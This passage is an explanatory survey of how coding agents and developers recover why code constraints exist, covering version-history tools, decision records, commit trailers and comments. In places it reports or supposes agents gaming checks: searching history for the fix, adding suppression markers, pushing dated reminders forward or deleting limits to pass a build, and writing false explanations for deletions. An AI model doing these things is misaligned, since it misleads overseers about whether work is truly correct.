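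Sun and colleagues accepted the low precision because a missed sentence is lost for good, while the summarising step or the reader can discard a wrong one. This filtering didn't always work. Argus described a need for nine commits that had none according to the annotators, and it listed rejected alternatives for another nine cases that had none. In the OkHttp issue, it mistook a suggested workaround for an alternative to the change, although a later comment explained that the affected program already contained the workaround and still crashed.

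Errors like this matter more when a developer is removing a constraint than when she is getting to know a project. If Argus returns nothing, she knows to look elsewhere or ask someone, but if it returns a plausible reason from an unrelated discussion, she may stop searching. She may then keep an unneeded constraint for a purpose it never had, or remove one that is still needed after finding that the reason Argus gave no longer applies.

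Twelve Java programmers rated Argus's summaries for 18 commits. In 29 of 35 ratings (82.9%), they agreed that the summary helped them understand why the change was made, and in 30 (85.7%) they agreed that it could save effort. These are opinions, since nobody timed the programmers or tested their understanding. They also saw only the summary, the commit message and the diff, so they had little chance of noticing a plausible but false reason. Three asked for links from each summary to its sources, which would at least let readers check it. Argus already records the sentences it used, so the links should be easy to add.

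### What history does for coding agents

An agent can run all the commands above, and several research groups have tested whether past changes help agents write better code. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, had a model condense each accepted pull request into a card with a summary, search terms, motivation and solution. Their system, Chronos, links cards whose pull requests changed mostly the same files, cite each other, or have some other recorded connection. When an agent describes its task, Chronos returns up to five cards with similar summaries and up to five more found by following links. The links help because a fix and its later correction may describe different symptoms.

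Chronos raised the average share of issues that six models solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 69.2% to 72.9%. It also raised the share solved by one of those models, MiniMax M2.5, from 48.3% to 51.7% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro and from 41.0% to 43.5% on a set of 200 feature requests.

Some of this improvement may not come from the history. The full system uses two agents that each write a patch and a third that chooses between them, while the comparison system has one agent and one attempt. When Yin and colleagues gave the history to a single agent, MiniMax solved 78.4% or 77.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, depending on its instructions, compared with 76.4% without Chronos. That is a gain of ten or seven issues out of 500, but each result comes from a single run, and the instructions had also changed. Five runs of the full system differed from one another by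 up to five issues. History alone could therefore help only a little on this test.

The evidence that Chronos finds relevant material is stronger. Two members of the team judged whether the cards were useful for each of 100 tasks. On average, 2.87 cards in ten were useful, compared with 1.24 when the system searched by similarity alone. They did not judge whether the model had summarised the old pull requests accurately.

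Jiang and colleagues studied a narrower use of history, repairing code that an agent has just broken. Their system, RucTangle, divides a large patch into smaller commits, writes a message for each, and checks that the code still runs after each commit. It then uses `git bisect` to find the commit that probably caused the failure. They tested it on 453 agent-written patches that had broken passing tests, giving two models three attempts at each repair. A repair succeeded if it fixed the failures without breaking any other test. The success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron.

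Four more models each attempted 150 of the patches once. Two improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. All six models fixed the original failures more often with RucTangle, but five of them also broke other tests more often. For GPT-6-Luna, the share of attempts that broke something new rose from 34.0% to 43.3%. The extra information seems to have made the models more likely to change code, and some of those changes removed behaviour that another test relied on.

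In one case that Jiang and colleagues describe, knowing the purpose of a line did prevent a wrongful removal. An agent working on pydantic-xml, a library for reading XML files, had added a call that marks a piece of the file as processed. The call also erased the contents of that piece, and the agent had placed it before the code that reads them. In one attempt without the history, Qwen removed the call. The failing test passed, but three others failed because the library now reported processed pieces as unexpected input. In an attempt with the history, Qwen read the commit message, which explained the call's purpose, and moved the call to after the code that reads the contents. That fixed the failure and broke nothing else. This is a single pair of attempts, but it resembles the payment case, where knowing the purpose of the limit provides an option besides keeping or deleting it.

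A commit message can also give a false reason. In poethepoet, a tool for running project tasks, an agent had deleted code that put line breaks at the end of the help text, and eight tests failed. `git bisect` identified the right commit, but RucTangle's generated message described the line breaks as "redundant" because other code already handled them. In one attempt, Qwen found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but each time it returned to the message and suggested that the tests might be wrong instead. It ran out of steps without changing anything. In another attempt with the same message, it restored the code and all eight tests passed. Nemotron got the tests to pass in all three of its attempts with the history and in none without it.

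A version history that contains a false commit message can still be useful if the agent checks the message against the diff and the tests. Agents don't do this reliably, and some also follow outdated instruction files when the code contradicts them. The problem may grow as agents write more commit messages, because a model that mistakenly deletes code can also write a confident explanation of why the deletion was safe. In this case eight tests contradicted the explanation, but nothing would have contradicted a similar explanation for deleting a rate limit that had no test.

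These experiments measure how often agents fix issues and bugs, not how often they correctly decide whether to remove a constraint. An agent that deletes an untested limit while fixing something else would still count as successful, and an agent that leaves in place a limit that is no longer needed is not penalized. No published study appears to have measured whether access to version history improves removal decisions.

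Such a study would be feasible. Researchers could collect constraints that developers removed and soon had to restore, along with others whose removal caused no trouble for years. They could then reset each project to the day before the removal and ask agents to keep or remove the constraint, with and without the history up to that day. They would have to count wrongful removals and wrongful retentions separately, because an agent that never removes anything would make no wrongful removals. The labels would be imperfect, since some harmful removals go unnoticed, but they would measure the decision to keep or remove a constraint much more directly than a count of solved issues does.

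### Why tests of agents restrict access to history

Designers of coding tests have good reason to be wary of version history because it can contain the answer. They usually build a task from a real bug by resetting a project to just before the fix. If the later commits are still in the repository, an agent can run `git log --all`, find the fix and copy it. Chronos therefore ignores any pull request created or merged after the task's date. Lin and colleagues removed the Git records altogether because their agents had to reconstruct the original commits.

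The same problem arises in training, where a model earns a reward for passing the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes removing all commits made after the original pull request from each training task, because they might reveal the fix. Models still searched the history in 21.11% of attempts, and these attempts succeeded slightly less often than average (56.55% against 59.99%). With the later commits gone, searching the history no longer gave models an unfair advantage.

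The Qwen Team lists searching version history among the behaviours that can lead to cheating. During training, it also penalised attempts that matched risky patterns, such as looking up commit identifiers or using repository records that might reveal the fix. An agent trying to learn why a rate limit exists would also look up commit identifiers. A model trained under such a penalty could learn to avoid old commits even when they hold the only explanation of a constraint, though the Qwen Team did not test for this. Removing only the history after the task's date carries less of this risk, because it hides the fix but keeps everything a developer could have read at the time.

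## Recording a decision and its reasons when it is made

Old commits often show what a change did but not why anyone needed it, and sometimes nobody wrote the reason down. A team can spare later readers the search by recording its reasons when it makes the decision. Programmers usually do this in a decision record, a short dated document that states a decision, its context and its consequences.

The idea began outside software, around 1970, when the planning theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz developed issue-based information systems for debates about public planning. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that these systems set out the issues people raised, the positions they took, and the arguments for and against each position. In 2005, the software researchers Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch described how a project loses design knowledge that exists only in its architects'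 heads. Later writers call this loss knowledge vaporization. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) connects it with broken design rules and with obsolete decisions that teams go on maintaining. The loss can therefore cause teams to remove constraints that are still needed, as well as to keep obsolete ones.

### Nygard's format

Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record (ADR) in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, a 2011 post on the website of Cognitect, a software company. He describes a newcomer who is puzzled by an old decision and can't find the reason for it, so she can only blindly accept it or blindly change it. A team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything, while changing one blindly may damage something that nobody has tested yet.

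Nygard's record has five parts. The title is a short noun phrase. The status is "proposed" or "accepted", and later perhaps "deprecated" or "superseded". The context describes the forces behind the decision in neutral language, and the decision is written in full sentences beginning "We will". The consequences section covers the bad consequences as well as the good ones. The whole record is one or two pages long and is kept in the project's repository as a numbered text file.

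When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links it to the new one. Suppose the retailer in the payment case raises its limit from 40 to 48. If somebody edited the old record, a later reader would not see that the company once chose 40, or why. With two records, she can compare the reasons and go back to 40 if the new limit causes trouble.

### A record for the payment limit

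A record of the original decision might look like this:

> **ADR 14: Limit on payment requests.** **Status:** Accepted, 4 March 2024. **Context:** The processor suspends any shop that sends more than 50 requests a second. It suspended our account on 26 February, and we took no payments for an afternoon. **Decision:** We will send at most 40 requests a second, using `max_requests_per_second` in `payments.conf`. **Rejected alternative:** We rejected a limit of 48 because our two servers count requests separately and can together exceed the limit by up to 5. **Consequences:** The account stays open during sales, but customers wait when more than 40 payments arrive in a second. Our tests will pass without the limit, because the test processor never suspends anyone. **Owner:** The payments manager owns this limit and handles the contract with the processor. **Removal:** We will remove the limit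 if we leave this processor, or if it confirms in writing that it no longer suspends shops for sending too many requests. If it changes its limit, we will review ours.

Nygard's format does not include the rejected alternative, the owner or the removal condition, but they are important to someone who wants to remove the limit. An agent that knew only about the ceiling of 50 might reasonably propose a limit of 48, and the two servers could then send 53 requests in one second. Because the record explains why the team rejected 48, the agent can check whether the servers still count separately. If they now share one counter, 48 may be safe.

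The removal condition gives the agent something specific to check. The agent may be able to find out on its own whether the shop still uses this processor, and it can ask the payments manager about the ceiling. The record identifies the manager by role because the person in the job may change.

Two other well-known templates have room for more information than Nygard's. Jeff Tyree and Art Akerman published theirs in 2005, and MADR (Markdown Architectural Decision Records) dates from 2018. The table shows where each template puts the information that a person or system needs before removing a constraint.

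| What the remover needs | Nygard | Tyree and Akerman | Full MADR template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need | Context | Issue and assumptions | Context and problem statement |
| Rejected alternatives | No separate part | Positions and argument | Considered options, with pros and cons |
| The current owner | None | None | None, though it lists who decided |
| The removal condition | None | None | Optional note on when to revisit the decision |

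Brandes points out that architecture decision records have no place for the authority behind a decision or for a way to challenge it. He describes them as records of a team's own choice, which the team can revisit. Leaving out the owner is reasonable when the records' readers can reverse the decisions themselves. An agent usually lacks that authority, so it needs to know whom to ask.

More fields also take more effort to fill in. Nogueira and colleagues had 33 software engineering students write one record with Nygard's template and another with MADR, a week apart. Nygard's template had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1, compared with about 0.7 for MADR. But comprehension, which meant being able to find the main fields, made up only 15% of the score. The rest depended on how quickly the students worked, how often they needed help, how objective the template seemed, and whether they would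 recommend it. Several students said MADR explained the reasons more fully. The experiment is decent evidence that Nygard's template is easier to write in, but nobody tested whether a reader could use the records to make a later decision.

### How often teams keep records

*Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) reports that few open-source projects use decision records, though the number grows every year. About half of the GitHub repositories with any records had only one to five. *Context Matters* (2026), which reviews this study, takes the low count as a sign that many teams gave up after a trial. That seems likely, although a small project may also have made only a few decisions worth recording. Where teams kept recording decisions, several people usually shared the work.

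In *Architecture Decision Records*, de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) studied 5,800 records from 921 repositories. About 63% already had the status "accepted" or an equivalent when somebody added them. De Santana Junior and colleagues see this as bypassing the deliberation that a record is supposed to capture. The team may have had that discussion in a meeting or a pull request, but someone who reads only the record won't see it. The researchers also found mostly small correlations between using records and measures of project quality, such as how fast teams resolve issues. These correlations can't show whether records help, since teams may start keeping records because a project is already hard to understand.

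A record also has to show whether the decision still stands. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) collected 1,060 records from 36 repositories for *Premise Recovery in Software Design*. Their software could not read a status in 283 (27%) of them. Only 66 were marked as superseded, which could mean that teams seldom reverse their decisions or that they seldom mark the old record when they do.

Reversing one decision can also undermine another. The developers of Content Publisher, a British government publishing tool, decided in record 9 to save every revision of a document in the application's own database. This makes sense only because they had decided in record 2 to have such a database, but record 9 does not mention record 2. Sandulu and colleagues call the earlier decision a premise of the later one. Of the 58 premises whose type their annotators agreed on, 16 were not mentioned in the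 record that depended on them, so a developer who searched for references would miss them.

Language models can help find these links. Sandulu and colleagues hid the record numbers and asked models to pick out each decision's premises from the project's earlier records. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 found 87.4% of the 61 premises, and 73.8% of its suggestions were correct. A simple word comparison found 44.3% of the premises, and 49.1% of its suggestions were correct. Two Claude models had decided which pairs counted as premises, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

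The practical benefit may be modest. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three records that still had the status "accepted" after a team replaced a decision they depended on. The researchers searched for unmentioned links in only 30 of the 66 cases, so there may be more such records.

### Putting the record in the commit message

The payment limit is a single line in a settings file, and many teams would not consider it important enough for an architecture record. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, argues that developers make far more of these small decisions than architectural ones and lose the reasons for them more often. He proposes recording the reasons in the commit message, using Git trailers. A trailer is a labelled line at the end of a commit message that Git can find and print separately. In Lore, the commit that introduced the payment limit might have this message:

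```
Keep payment requests below the processor's ceiling

Constraint: Processor suspends shops above 50 requests a second
Rejected: Limit of 48 | two servers can overshoot by 5 together
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Check the processor's contract before raising this
Not-tested: Suspension; the test processor never suspends anyone
```

The first line gives the purpose of the change, because the diff already shows what changed. Other trailers can record the author's confidence, how much of the system the change might affect, what the author tested, and which earlier commits are related. All of them are optional. Before an agent edits a file, it can run `lore context` with the file's name to collect the trailers from that file's history.

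Stetsenko claims that commit messages have several advantages over separate files for recording decisions. People often forget to update a separate file when the code changes, whereas a commit message stays attached to the change it explains. Every project that uses Git already has commit messages, so a team needs no new database or server. An agent needs no special support because it only has to run commands and read text.

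But a commit message can become outdated even though it never changes, for example if the processor raises its ceiling. The team can update the status of a separate record, while Lore relies on a command, `lore stale`, to list constraints that may be out of date. Squashing commits can also drop the trailers from the main history. And an agent might take "Reversibility: clean" to mean that removing the limit is safe, when it means only that the commit is easy to undo.

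Stetsenko concedes that separate records remain better for decisions that affect many parts of a system. He accepts that Lore can't make authors trustworthy, though he thinks a fixed format makes their claims easier to audit. He suggests automatic checks to catch some of the poor messages that reviewers may approve without reading.

He reports no experiment but proposes one in which two teams would do the same project for six months, with only one of them using Lore. He would measure how often agents succeed, how long they take to reach a correct solution, how often they propose an approach the team has already rejected, and how many rounds of review each change needs. With only one team using Lore and one without it, it would be hard to tell the effect of Lore from ordinary differences between the teams.

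### Reasons that a model supplies later

Most existing constraints have no record, and a language model asked to write one from the code may leave out the reason. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the message and diff of each of 30 commits and compared the models' descriptions with the developers' own. Gemini 3 Pro's were the most similar by automatic measures, but when one of the researchers read them, many described what had changed and left out why. In one Hadoop commit, developers had moved a calculation out of a frequently used part of the program because it was holding up other work. Gemini listed the classes involved and didn't mention the delay. Showing the model examples of good descriptions made its answers shorter but did not supply the missing reasons.

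Models are better at generating reasons when they are given the problem and the decision. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) took 100 decisions from GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They asked five models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period to explain each decision, with three prompting methods. On average, the models produced 62.7% to 71.5% of the arguments that human experts had given, but only 23.7% to 27.8% of the models' arguments matched one of the experts'. Zhou and colleagues judged another 64% to 69%, which no expert had mentioned, to be correct and helpful, and only 1.6% to 3.2% to be misleading.

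These results are good for someone still making a decision, since extra arguments may improve it, but much less reassuring for someone who wants to know why a team made a decision years ago. About two-thirds of the models' arguments were sound but, as far as the original discussions show, played no part in the decisions. Some may have been real reasons that the experts left out, but a reader can't tell which.

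Suppose a model has to explain the limit of 40 and finds that the payment service used to write to an old database. It may conclude that the limit protects the database from overload. This explanation is believable because engineers do set limits for that purpose, but it is false. If the company has since replaced the database, an agent that trusts the explanation will delete the limit, and the processor may suspend the account during the next sale. A false reason can also lead the company to keep a number that an engineer merely copied from a manual.

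Brandes observes that a record written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it apart from a rationalisation. US courts deal with a similar problem when they review federal agencies. They judge an agency's action on the reasons it gave at the time, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that the agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones.

A team that reconstructs old reasons can take a similar precaution by giving the record the status "reconstructed", including the date it was written, and linking each reason to the comment or discussion that supports it. If nothing supports a reason, the team should mark it as unknown. An agent can then treat the record as a lead to follow up before removing anything.

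### Whether records are worth the effort

Writing records takes time, and nobody will consult most of them. A survey of 2,000 open-source projects, which Nogueira and colleagues summarise, found that developers rarely wrote down their architectural reasons because the work conflicted with fast development. If a record takes 20 minutes to write and saves a later reader two hours of searching, the team recovers its time when one record in six is used this way. That rate is plausible for the payment limit, which customers notice at every sale, but not for most lines of code.

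Evidence from companies is limited but encouraging. *Introducing Architecture Decision Records in Practice* describes interviews with seven people at a company, followed by three months of observing its developers use decision records. The records helped the developers share knowledge and choose what to document. They did not solve the problem of documenting components that several teams share, where it may be unclear which team should keep the record.

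Records also go out of date, and an agent that follows an old one can do harm, as it can with an outdated instruction file. But a dated record only describes the situation on that date. ADR 14 records that in March 2024 the processor suspended shops that exceeded 50 requests a second, which will still be true if the ceiling later changes. A reader may wrongly assume that the reason still applies, and a removal condition helps because it shows what to check.

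One way to reduce the effort is to have agents write the records as they work. Stetsenko argues that an agent already has the context of a decision when it commits the code, so people only need to review what it writes. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system that records a model's assumptions while the model writes code, including routine ones that are too numerous for people to document. An agent that tried a limit of 48 and rejected it can note this before the session ends and the information is lost. But an agent can record only the information it has, so if the manager agreed to the limit in a phone call with the processor, she has to add that herself.

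People make many decisions in meetings, and a model can draft records from meeting transcripts too. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that extracts decisions from a transcript, critiques its own list, and writes a record of each one in Nygard's format. The paper reports tests on transcripts from four student teams and one team of senior researchers. Experienced architects found 23 decisions, and the system's records covered about 18 of them. Participants agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings, though the records described their own projects and they could fill in gaps from memory.

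The system also invented facts and overstated agreement. In the record for a student game project, it wrote that the network had to support "5000+ Daily Active Users". Nobody had mentioned that figure; the system had copied it from another project's record while looking for background material. It also recorded some tentative ideas as accepted decisions. Such errors could badly mislead a person or system deciding later whether to remove a constraint, because a false requirement looks like a reason to keep the constraint, and a record marked "accepted" suggests that somebody with authority agreed to the decision.

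Da Silva and Gama conclude that such systems replace the work of writing records with the lighter work of reviewing them. Reviewing is probably quicker, but software can do only a small part of it. Brandes tested the automatic check for his own record format and found that it accepted a record with several of the most important fields empty. Even his stricter checks can't detect a well-formed record that is false. Someone who took part in the decision has to read the draft while they still remember the decision. If an agent produces 50 drafts a day, that person may start approving them unread.

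## Comments that give reasons, warnings and admitted shortcuts

Few teams will write a decision record for every limit, check and retry in their code, but an engineer can put a one-line comment above any of them in seconds. Whoever opens the file to delete a line will see the comment, while finding the commit message or record that explains the line may take several steps. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, three sets of built-in instructions require the agent to read code before editing it. An agent that follows them should at least have the nearby comments in view when it makes a change.

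### Four kinds of comment

How much a comment helps depends on what its author wrote down. The table sorts comments by what a person or agent can learn from them before removing a constraint.

| Kind | Example | What the remover learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | `# Processor suspends shops above 50 requests a second` | Why the constraint exists |
| Warning | `# Do not reorder these two lines` | That somebody feared a problem |
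| Suppression marker | `import delay_log  # noqa: F401` | That somebody overrode an automatic checker |
| Admitted shortcut | `# TODO: use one request counter for both servers` | That the author thought the code unfinished |

A reader can check whether a constraint still applies only if the comment gives the reason for it. The agent in the payment case can find out whether the processor still suspends shops that send more than 50 requests a second. It can't check a warning like "do not reorder", because it doesn't know what problem to look for. Readers will either obey that warning indefinitely out of caution or ignore it because they are in a hurry.

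A suppression marker silences a checker, a program that reads code and reports likely mistakes. In the example, `F401` is the checker's code for an import that the file never uses, and `noqa` makes the checker skip that line. If importing `delay_log` starts the recording of payment delays, an agent removing unused imports would stop the recording, which nothing else in the file mentions. The marker suggests that somebody kept the import on purpose, but they may only have wanted to silence the warning. A few more words, such as "importing this starts the delay log", would make the reason clear.

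Suppression markers also differ from the other kinds of comment because they switch off a constraint, the checker's rule, for one line. Deleting the marker restores the constraint. An agent that has to get a checker to pass may find it easier to add a marker, and so remove the constraint on that line, than to fix the code.

A comment that admits a shortcut is easy to misread as permission to remove it immediately. An engineer who writes "TODO: remove this hack" usually means that the hack should be removed once something better is in place. Until then, it may be the only thing preventing a failure.

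### Rewriting a bare warning

Suppose the payment service starts up like this:

```
# Do not reorder!
load_limits()
open_connections()
```

Opening connections is slow, so an agent with the task of speeding up the start might want to do it first. The engineer who wrote the warning could have written this instead:

```
# Load the limits before opening connections. A connection opened
# earlier sends requests with no limit, and the processor suspends
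# shops above 50 a second. The order stops mattering once
# open_connections() loads the limits itself.
load_limits()
open_connections()
```

The agent can now read `open_connections()` to check whether the condition for removal holds. If it doesn't, the agent can infer from the comment how to get the faster start safely, by first making `open_connections()` load the limits and then changing the order.

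The engineer could also have `open_connections()` stop with an error when it finds no limits. This would enforce the order better than any comment can, and the comment would only have to explain why the order matters. But the check would be one more constraint that somebody may later want to remove.

### Self-admitted technical debt

Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab introduced the term self-admitted technical debt in 2014 for incomplete, defective or temporary code that a developer knowingly adds and acknowledges in a comment. They read 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects and collected 62 phrases that signal such debt, including "hack", "fixme" and "hope everything will work" (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019, *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*). Between 2.4% and 31% of each project's files contained admitted debt. Experienced developers had introduced most of it, and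 tight deadlines made no clear difference.

Admitted debt is less common as a share of all comments. Maldonado and Shihab later classified 33,093 comments from five other projects by hand and found that 2,457 (7.4%) admitted debt. Most concerned poor design (such as a method that had grown too complex) or missing features. Developers also leave many such comments beside conditionals and error handling, where constraints in code usually are.

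Searching for the 62 phrases is simple but unreliable. About a quarter of the comments it flags aren't admissions of debt, and it misses far more than it finds. Sierra and colleagues compare detection methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The phrase search scored 0.123, a classifier trained on comments labelled by people scored 0.576, and a later system that combines several classifiers' votes scored 0.737. An agent that searches a project for TODO and FIXME will therefore find the debt that developers tagged, but will miss a remark such as "this isn't very solid".

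Half of the developers Cassee and Di Penta surveyed thought it better to discuss admitted debt in an issue tracker than in the code. A tracker has room for a discussion and can name the person responsible. But an agent that is about to delete a line may never open the tracker, and old tickets can be lost. A short comment with the reason and a link to the issue reduces both problems.

### How long admitted shortcuts last

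*An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, by Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, draws on the history of five Java projects. Developers had removed between 40.5% and 90.6% of the admitted debt, depending on the project, and the median time before removal ranged from 18 to 172 days. On average, the developer who introduced the debt also removed 54.5% of it, and debt that other people removed had lasted longer.

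Authors clear up many of their own shortcuts within months, while they still remember why they took them. An old TODO is therefore more likely to belong to somebody who has forgotten the reason or left, and some TODOs last for more than ten years. The range of 18 to 172 days covers only debt that somebody removed, so it doesn't show how long the rest will stay.

Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, looked at what happened to the code when these comments disappeared. After discarding false alarms, such as moved or reworded comments, they had 1,691 removals from the same five projects. The table sums their counts across the projects.

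| What happened to the code | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Developer deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Developer changed the method | 779 | 46% |
| Developer left the method unchanged | 176 | 10% |

Zampetti and colleagues count a comment's removal as accidental when the whole class or method containing it was deleted. This definition makes 44% of removals accidental overall. Their abstract gives a range of 20% to 50%, but their counts run from 26% in Apache Camel to 60% in Log4j and Tomcat.

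"Accidental" is probably too strong for some of these cases. One comment in Camel suggested that certain lookup methods could be removed, and the message for the commit that deleted them mentioned the deletion. But only about 8% of all 1,691 removals had a commit message that mentioned the debt, even indirectly, so the message usually doesn't show whether a developer solved the problem or just deleted the comment.

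A few of the removals directly involved constraints. In 106 cases, developers dealt with the debt by changing a conditional, meaning code that runs only if some test is true. In 29 of these they deleted a block of code, often a workaround, that contained the conditional, and in 11 they deleted a check that had to pass before an operation could run. In 17 they added such a check, so removing debt can create constraints as well as remove them.

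Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *Wait For It*, read a sample from the same data by hand. In 166 of 286 cases (58%), the commit that removed the comment did not fix the problem. This roughly agrees with Zampetti's result, but the two studies share their projects, so neither independently confirms the other. Of 43 comments requesting clarification, developers removed 33 without answering the question. One of these, in Camel, was "TODO why zero?", and the commit that deleted it gave no explanation. Its writer had noticed a constraint with no recorded reason, and the deletion removed that observation from the current code.

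Reasons can disappear the same way. Another Camel comment explained that some operating systems, such as Windows, can have trouble deleting files, so the program may need to retry a few times. A developer later removed the comment and the surrounding code. Perhaps simpler code had made the retries unnecessary, but if Windows users start reporting undeleted files, the explanation will exist only in the project's history.

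### Comments that wait for an event

Some admitted shortcuts include a condition for their removal. Maipradit and colleagues call this "on-hold" debt, because the developer is waiting for an event or for somebody else to add a feature. In one Camel file, a developer had copied code from the Spring framework and noted that Camel could drop the copy if Spring fixed a particular bug or made one of its methods overridable. In Gerrit, a code-review tool, a developer left a comment to remove some code "when Guice fixes its issue 745". These comments are more useful than a plain TODO because a later reader can check whether the event has happened.

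On-hold comments are also fairly rare. Maipradit and colleagues found 27 among the 286 comments in their sample, and 293 among 5,529 in a larger collection. They trained a classifier to recognise on-hold comments, first replacing each date, version, bug number, web address and product name with a general label so that it could learn the pattern from many projects. Given a random on-hold comment and a random comment of another kind, the classifier has about an 83% chance of scoring the on-hold one higher. A second step identifies what the developer is waiting for, and was correct for 90% of the conditions.

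Software can then look up the bug in its tracker and flag the comment if the bug is closed. A closed bug does not by itself justify removing the workaround, because the maintainers may have closed it without a fix, or the project may still use an older version of the library. In Gerrit's case, a developer would have to check that Gerrit had moved to a version of Guice with the fix.

When no event will settle the matter, the author can set a date:

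```
// TODO [2027-03-01]: Ask the processor whether its ceiling is still 50.
```

Some tools fail the build, the automated process that checks and assembles a program, once such a date has passed. For example, a rule in `eslint-plugin-unicorn`, an add-on for the JavaScript checker ESLint, reads the date in brackets and reports an error from that day on. The rule also accepts other conditions, such as a dependency reaching a certain version. Unlike a law with a sunset provision, the payment limit stays in force after the date. The error only prompts somebody to review the limit.

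The person who gets the error may have nothing to do with the limit. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake on 2 March 2027 and the build fails, the quickest fix is to move the date forward a year. An agent told to get the build to pass could do the same, or delete the comment or the limit. A team can reduce this risk by sending an expired reminder to the owner as a task instead of failing the build, but a task is easier to ignore. Checks that depend on today's date also make old versions of the code fail, which interferes with `git bisect` unless the engineer turns the checks off.

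### When the code changes and the comment does not

Comments do not affect how a program runs, so no test fails when one becomes outdated. In the simplest case, a developer changes the payment limit from 40 to 48 but leaves the comment above it explaining why it is 40. A reader can see that mismatch at once, but an outdated comment is harder to notice if the two servers start sharing a counter, because that change is in another file. A comment, like a commit message, can also become outdated when the processor raises its ceiling.

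The Tomcat project had a mildly misleading comment. Its developers had left a TODO about support for asynchronous requests, and a later commit seems to have added that support without touching the comment. Somebody eventually deleted the comment with the message "Remove completed TODOs". In the meantime, a reader could have believed that the work was still outstanding.

In 2007, Lin Tan and colleagues used a program called iComment to find disagreements between comments and code. It extracts rules from comments, such as that the caller must hold a lock (a device that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once), and checks whether the code follows them. It found 60 disagreements in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, of which the researchers judged 33 to be bugs in the code and 27 to be bad comments.

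Neither the comment nor the code deserves automatic trust. Always believing the comment would have been wrong in 27 of the 60 cases, and always believing the code would have been wrong in the other 33. These figures don't show how many comments are outdated, because iComment handled only a few kinds of rule. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Codex wrongly trusted the text when it rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. Wrongly trusting the code over a warning about locks is just as serious, because the code may run correctly for months before two operations collide.

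The link between admitted debt and bugs appears weak. Sierra and colleagues report that Wehaibi and colleagues compared files with and without admitted debt in five projects and found no clear relation to the number of defects. Changes involving admitted debt were harder to make but less likely to introduce later defects. Miyake and colleagues found that commented code needed more fixes afterwards, whether or not the comments admitted debt. This is probably because developers comment on code that is already difficult, so the result is no reason to write fewer comments.

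A comment can stay accurate longer if it leaves out details that the code already shows. "Keep this below the processor's ceiling, which was 50 in March 2024" omits the current limit, so it remains true if somebody changes that limit from 40 to 48.

### Shortcuts that developers attribute to AI

Developers have also started to use comments to record doubts about AI-generated code. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects on GitHub for comments that mention generating code with tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. They collected 6,540 different comments from November 2022 to July 2025. They then searched these for TODO, FIXME, HACK and XXX, checked the results by hand, and found 81 in which developers admitted technical debt.

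Of the 81, 33 concerned design, 17 unfinished features, 17 missing tests, 11 defects and 3 documentation. Al Mujahid and Imran compared these with an earlier collection of admitted debt. Design made up 41% of their collection and 72% of the earlier one, while testing made up 21% and 2%. They suggest that developers who use AI accept a first version quickly and put off testing it. That is plausible, but the earlier comments came from Java projects and were found by a different method, so AI tools may not explain the whole difference.

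They also sorted the comments by the role developers thought AI had played. In 34 the developer was unsure whether AI-written code was correct, in 22 they blamed it for a problem, and in 19 they had used AI to deal with existing debt. The other 6 were unclear. One developer in the unsure group had accepted a set of validators (checks that reject bad input) and noted that somebody should verify them. Another had accepted a function from Copilot and admitted having "no clue what the regex is doing". A regex, or regular expression, is a text-matching pattern that programmers often use to decide which input to accept.

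These comments are awkward for anyone who wants to remove such a check, because its author may never have known why it works the way it does, so asking the author or reading the commit message won't help much. But a reader who sees the comment at least knows they have to work out the check's effect from the code and from trials. Otherwise, they might assume that an odd pattern reflects a requirement that somebody understood. The study can't show how common this is, because it includes only developers who mentioned both the tool and the problem.

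### Whether agents take notice of comments

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested how the state of a project's code affects an agent's work. Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same, but one of each pair had far more of the problems reported by SonarQube, a code checker. To make each pair, they had agents either clean up a messy project or degrade a clean one, then ran the project's tests to confirm that its behaviour had not changed. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

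Cleaner code made almost no difference to the agent's success. The pass rate was 91.3% on the cleaner side and 92.1% on the messier side. But on the cleaner side the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Results varied a lot between tasks, and the cleaner side needed more tokens on 11 of the 27 main tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and wrote the tasks.

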